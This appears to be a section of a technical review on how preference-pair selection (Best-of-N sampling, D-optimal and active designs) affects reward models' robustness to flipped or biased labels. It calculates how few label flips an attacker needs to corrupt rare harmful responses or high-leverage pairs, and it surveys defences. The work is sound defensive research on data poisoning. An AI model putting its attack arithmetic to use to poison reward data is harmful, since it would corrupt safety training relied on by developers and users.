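In practice, the rejected response usually comes from the same N candidates as the chosen one, either a random one or the worst. The better response then always wins, so the Bradley-Terry gaps would grow without limit if they had no bound. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with bounded rewards, the learned gaps approach those of the independent versions as N grows.

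A larger N also concentrates the comparisons on fewer pairs. The graph tends towards a star centred on the best response if the rejected response is drawn independently, and towards a single edge between the best and worst responses if the rejected response is the worst of N. This lowers the connectivity degree (the generalised spectral gap from the previous section), and the lower bound that Pukdee and colleagues prove for it shrinks exponentially in N.

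The theory assumes honest labels, but we can calculate what the same trade-off means for an attacker. Suppose the language model writes A, B, C and D equally often, the rejected response is an independent draw, and the dataset has 10,000 labels. The table shows roughly how many labels an attacker must flip to make two responses tie under a Bradley-Terry fit.

| Responses to bring level | N = 2 | N = 8 |
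|---|---|---|
| A and B, the two best | 310 | 1,350 |
| C and D, the two worst | 520 | 26 |

With N = 8, the best response wins about 90% of all comparisons, so the evidence that A beats B is very strong. C wins only about 39 of the 10,000 comparisons and D almost none, and those 39 wins are nearly all the evidence that C is better than D. A larger N makes the top of the order harder to corrupt and the bottom much easier to corrupt.

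The bottom of the ranking matters when the aim is to keep a model from giving harmful answers. Suppose one kind of harmful response makes up 0.1% of what the model writes and is always the worst candidate when it appears. With N = 2, about 20 of 10,000 pairs would include it. With N = 8, about 11 would include it if the best candidate is paired with a random other one, and about 80 if the best is paired with the worst. Best-against-worst sampling therefore collects the most evidence about rare bad responses, and an attacker would have to flip more labels to overturn it.

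The experiments support the trade-off only in part. On synthetic data, a larger N gave higher accuracy when labels were few. From 8,192 labels upwards, N = 2 did at least as well as any larger N, and at 131,072 labels it beat N = 8 by up to 10 points. Pukdee and colleagues then used prompts from UltraFeedback, responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and labels from another reward model. A larger N again helped when labels were few, but a smaller N never did better, even with more labels. With N = 16, 2,048 labels gave the same accuracy as 8,192 labels with N = 2. The smaller dataset required twice as many generated responses, and 20 false labels would make up about 1% of it, compared with 0.24% of the larger one.

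They also varied how often the language model's responses came from different quality bands, keeping N at 4. For safety prompts, adding low-scoring responses improved accuracy most, and adding high-scoring ones reduced it. Their explanation is that the gap between two responses grows with the share of the model's output that falls between them in quality, and mediocre answers fall between harmful and acceptable ones. Adding low-scoring responses should also increase the number of labels near the bottom, where an attacker needs the fewest flips.

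With a large N, a dataset depends on more judgements than its label count suggests. Finding the best of N responses in a knockout tournament takes N − 1 comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues give the figure as about $\log_2N$, but that is the number of rounds. With N = 16, each pair in the dataset depends on 15 judgements. An error in the final goes straight into the dataset, while errors in earlier rounds may matter less.

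### Choosing pairs by the information they add

Han and colleagues, whose subject is which pairs to label for post-training, suggest generating many responses and labelling only the most informative pairs. They study direct preference optimization (DPO). Their central quantity is the matrix

$$\Sigma_D=\mathbb{E}\big[g\,g^\top\big],$$

where $g$ is the gradient of a pair's reward gap with respect to the parameters, and the average is over the design $D$, the distribution from which they draw pairs. For a linear reward, $\Sigma_D$ is proportional to $G$ from the previous section divided by the number of labels. If every response has its own score, it is proportional to the Laplacian.

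A second matrix, $I$, measures how much the trained model's behaviour changes when a parameter changes. An error in a direction that hardly affects the model's output is cheap. Near the optimum, the loss in the training objective is a quadratic function of the parameter error, with $I$ as the weights, and the error's covariance is of order $\Sigma_D^+/n$ for $n$ labels. Multiplying the two gives the criterion that the best design minimises:

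$$\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{+}\big).$$

Han and colleagues prove that, up to constants, this quantity divided by $n$ is an upper bound on DPO's loss and a lower bound on any method's loss. The quantity depends on the unknown true parameters, so they evaluate it at the starting model's parameters instead. If these are close to the true ones, the substitution worsens the result by at most a constant factor.

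When every response to a prompt has its own score, the criterion has a simple meaning in terms of resistance. If the model gives response $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, then up to a constant it equals

$$\sum_{i<j}\pi_i\pi_j\,R(i,j),$$

half the average resistance between two responses drawn from the model. A response that the model seldom gives adds little to the sum, so the best design can leave it with a high resistance.

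In synthetic tests, the design based on the starting model did almost as well as one based on the true parameters. Sampling all pairs uniformly did worse, and sampling responses in proportion to the model's own probabilities did worst.

Researchers trained GPT-2-large on IMDb film reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the reward. In one test, they selected 175 of 1,000 prompts, each with two responses. In the other, they generated eight responses to each of 175 prompts and selected one pair per prompt. In both tests, training on the chosen pairs gave a better balance between reward and distance from the starting model than training on an arbitrary selection.

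Pythia-2.8B was trained on 80,400 or 96,480 pairs selected from the 160,800 in the Anthropic-HH data. GPT-4.1 then compared the model's answers with the dataset's chosen answers. At all three sampling temperatures, it preferred the model's answers more often when the model was trained on these pairs than when it was trained on an arbitrary selection of the same size.

None of these language-model experiments compared responses to the same prompt in a cycle, because the IMDb selections kept one pair per prompt and the Anthropic-HH data contain only one pair for each comparison task. Any protection against a false label would have to come from similar pairs on other prompts. All the labels came from the usual honest process, so the results show that good selection reduces the number of labels needed, but not what happens when some labels are false.

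### Optimal designs and leverage

A design that reduces random error can still leave some labels with high leverage. The reward model discussed earlier learned from 996 coding labels about correctness and four medical labels about warnings. In this version of the example, the organiser can choose how to split the 1,000 labels, and 0.4% of the prompts users send are medical. The last column assumes the same random error on every label.

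| Choice of labels | Medical labels | Leverage of one medical label | Flips that erase the preference for warnings | Expected loss from random error (best = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to prompts | 4 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Criterion of Han and colleagues | 60 | 0.017 | 30 | 1 |
| D-optimal | 500 | 0.002 | 250 | 1.8 |

The criterion of Han and colleagues gives each feature labels in proportion to the square root of its importance. That raises the number of medical labels fifteenfold, so an attacker must corrupt more labels, and reducing random error also helps against corruption here. But medical questions are rare, and they still get few labels. The D-optimal design ignores how often users ask each kind of question. It is the hardest to corrupt, but it wastes labels if random error is the only concern.

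A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of $G$, which minimises the volume of the region of plausible parameters. In 1960, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that this design also minimises the largest prediction variance over all candidate pairs. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses this equivalence to select preference questions.

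The prediction variance of a pair with feature difference $z$ is proportional to $z^\top G^{-1}z$, which is also the leverage of a label on that pair. Adding weight to the pair raises $\log\det G$ at this same rate. In any design with $n$ labels and $d$ features, the average leverage of the labels is $d/n$. If some pair had higher leverage, moving weight to it would increase $\det G$. A D-optimal design maximizes $\det G$, so no pair in it has leverage above $d/n$, which is the lowest maximum any design can achieve.

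The cap limits the effect of a single label, but an attacker may flip many. Flipping a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels changes the gap on any available pair by at most $2\varepsilon d$. In the medical example, $d$ is 2, and flipping a quarter of the labels changes the gap by exactly 1, which erases the preference. With the 4,096 features of Llama-3.1-8B, the bound is above 80 when 1% of the labels are false, although the gap's possible range is only 2. No choice of pairs avoids this problem, because the leverages always add up to $d$.

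Asking about a few pairs many times can also give each label low leverage. The same paper cites an algorithm that needs only $d$ distinct pairs, although the largest prediction variance may be of order $\sqrt d$ times the lowest possible. As with the edges of a tree, the labels on each of these pairs have a total leverage of 1, however many there are. If one rater supplies all the labels on a pair, that rater alone determines the estimate in that direction, and no other labels can contradict it.

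### Letting earlier answers choose the next pair

Active selection alternates between collecting labels for a batch of pairs and using the updated model to choose the next batch. The usual rule, uncertainty sampling, picks pairs whose outcomes the model can't yet predict. A rule that favours high-leverage pairs gives the most influence to whoever labels them. A false label also changes which pairs are chosen next. Honest labels on those pairs may correct the error, unless the attacker labels them too.

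Attackers may even be able to influence which responses are compared. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that poisoned training examples made to look uncertain were much more effective under uncertainty sampling than under random selection, though it doesn't concern preference data.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test with preference data, in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*. An AI judge's errors may cancel out over a typical set of pairs but not over the pairs that a selection rule favours. For example, a judge might overrate detailed answers to medical questions and underrate them in coding. If the rule selects mostly medical pairs, the reward model learns to reward detail.

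The experiments used about 50,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons, 17 AI judges and small sets of human labels. Regret is the loss from acting on the learned reward, measured here in thousandths against a reference reward fitted to human votes.

| Selection rule | Regret | Accuracy on held-out human votes |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty (entropy) | 13.42 | 57.1% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.2% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.2% |
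| Du and colleagues' rule | 1.99 | 58.3% |

Uncertainty sampling led to almost three times the regret of random selection, and more than the starting model's 8.86. D-optimal selection halved the regret of random selection. Du and colleagues also propose a rule that gives less weight to pairs on which the judge's bias and the human preference would look alike. However, accuracy hardly differed between the methods, and the reward had only two features for human preference, so a larger model could behave differently. A biased judge also differs from an attacker, who would choose the labels that do the most damage.

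With accurate labels, the evidence for active selection is mixed. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports that, in experiments on Anthropic's data, D-optimal selection did well early but then struggled to improve because it does not use the answers it collects. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested DPO on models of up to seven billion parameters that generate new responses as they train. The active rule chose uncertain prompts and then the pairs with the largest predicted reward gap. It won no more comparisons than random selection and took about 20 times as long per cycle, though in some runs it prevented one small model, Gemma-2B, from losing general ability.

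This doesn't contradict Han and colleagues, who choose all the pairs in advance for coverage and test that choice against an arbitrary selection of pairs. Oh and colleagues suggest that a strong model's responses already vary enough for random pairs to train it well. If so, the savings that Han and colleagues found with GPT-2-large and Pythia-2.8B may shrink with newer models.

### Finding false labels afterwards

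The choice of pairs also affects how well an organiser can detect corruption later. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, ask how reliably anyone could tell a flipped label from an honest one if the true reward gap $d$ were known, each pair had one label and both cases were equally likely beforehand. The best possible test is wrong with probability

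$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}.$$

The chance that an uncorrupted label favours the median response over the 90th-percentile one is 36% with N = 2 and under 2% with N = 8. Wide gaps therefore make false labels easier to recognise. But finding every flipped label among 10,000 would require a log-odds gap of about 9.2, or odds of 10,000 to 1, on every pair.

Luo and colleagues give each label a weight and lower it when the model strongly predicts the opposite label. A low enough weight reverses the label. When they flipped 10% to 30% of the labels, the trained model's win rate didn't fall as that share grew. Their guarantee requires the first fit to point in roughly the right direction. In the original medical example, an attacker who flips three of the four medical labels reverses the first fit, and the method would then lower the weight of the one honest label.

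*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes removing the K pairs with the largest feature differences, where K is the most flips the defender expects. In a linear model, a flip's effect on the gradient depends only on the pair's feature difference, so the defender can calculate its size before training and doesn't need to identify false labels. A softer version gives such pairs less weight instead of removing them. Removal helped most when the attacker had concentrated on high-impact pairs, and it introduces a bias if there was no attack.

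The defence's score does not account for how many other labels cover the same direction. Every pair in the medical example has a feature difference of length 1, so the score does not distinguish a coding label from a medical label, although the medical label has about 250 times the leverage. The defence also removes pairs whose responses differ widely, and best-against-worst sampling produces many such pairs.

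### Spending a labelling budget

No published experiment appears to corrupt preference labels under several ways of choosing pairs and compare the damage. Wu varied the share of false labels, but only on HH-RLHF, which forms pairs in one way. The studies of Best-of-N data and of informative pairs vary how pairs are chosen but don't corrupt the labels. Du and colleagues come closest, because they vary how pairs are chosen under biased labels. The advice below therefore rests partly on calculation.

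The best-supported recommendation is to avoid pure uncertainty sampling when the labels come from AI judges with unknown biases. Du and colleagues tested this directly, and both random and D-optimal selection did much better than uncertainty sampling. Extending the advice to labels corrupted by deliberate attackers is an inference from how leverage works.

Different raters should label overlapping pairs from the same prompt, and the organiser should record who labelled what. This advice follows from the arithmetic of the four-response case, but nobody has tested it on a reward model. If budget or time allows only one rater per prompt, a pair labelled by someone else on a similar prompt is more useful than a second pair from the same rater. An organiser who still uses rankings can average the loss over each prompt's pairs. The InstructGPT developers did this to prevent overfitting, and it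 probably also limits the influence of dishonest raters.

For Best-of-N data, a large N is reasonable if labels are scarce and the order of good responses matters most. If the aim is to keep rare harmful responses at the bottom, it is better, according to the calculations above, to pair the best response with the worst or to add poor responses to the pool. Pukdee and colleagues found that, with honest labels, adding poor responses improved accuracy on safety prompts. Adding them should also make the result harder to corrupt, but this is an inference.

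At least for a linear reward, leverage depends on the features of the responses and not on which response wins, so an organiser can compute it before collecting any labels. The pairs with the highest leverage are the ones to send to several independent raters or to supplement with similar pairs. For a neural network whose features change during training, leverage is only a rough guide to which labels will matter.
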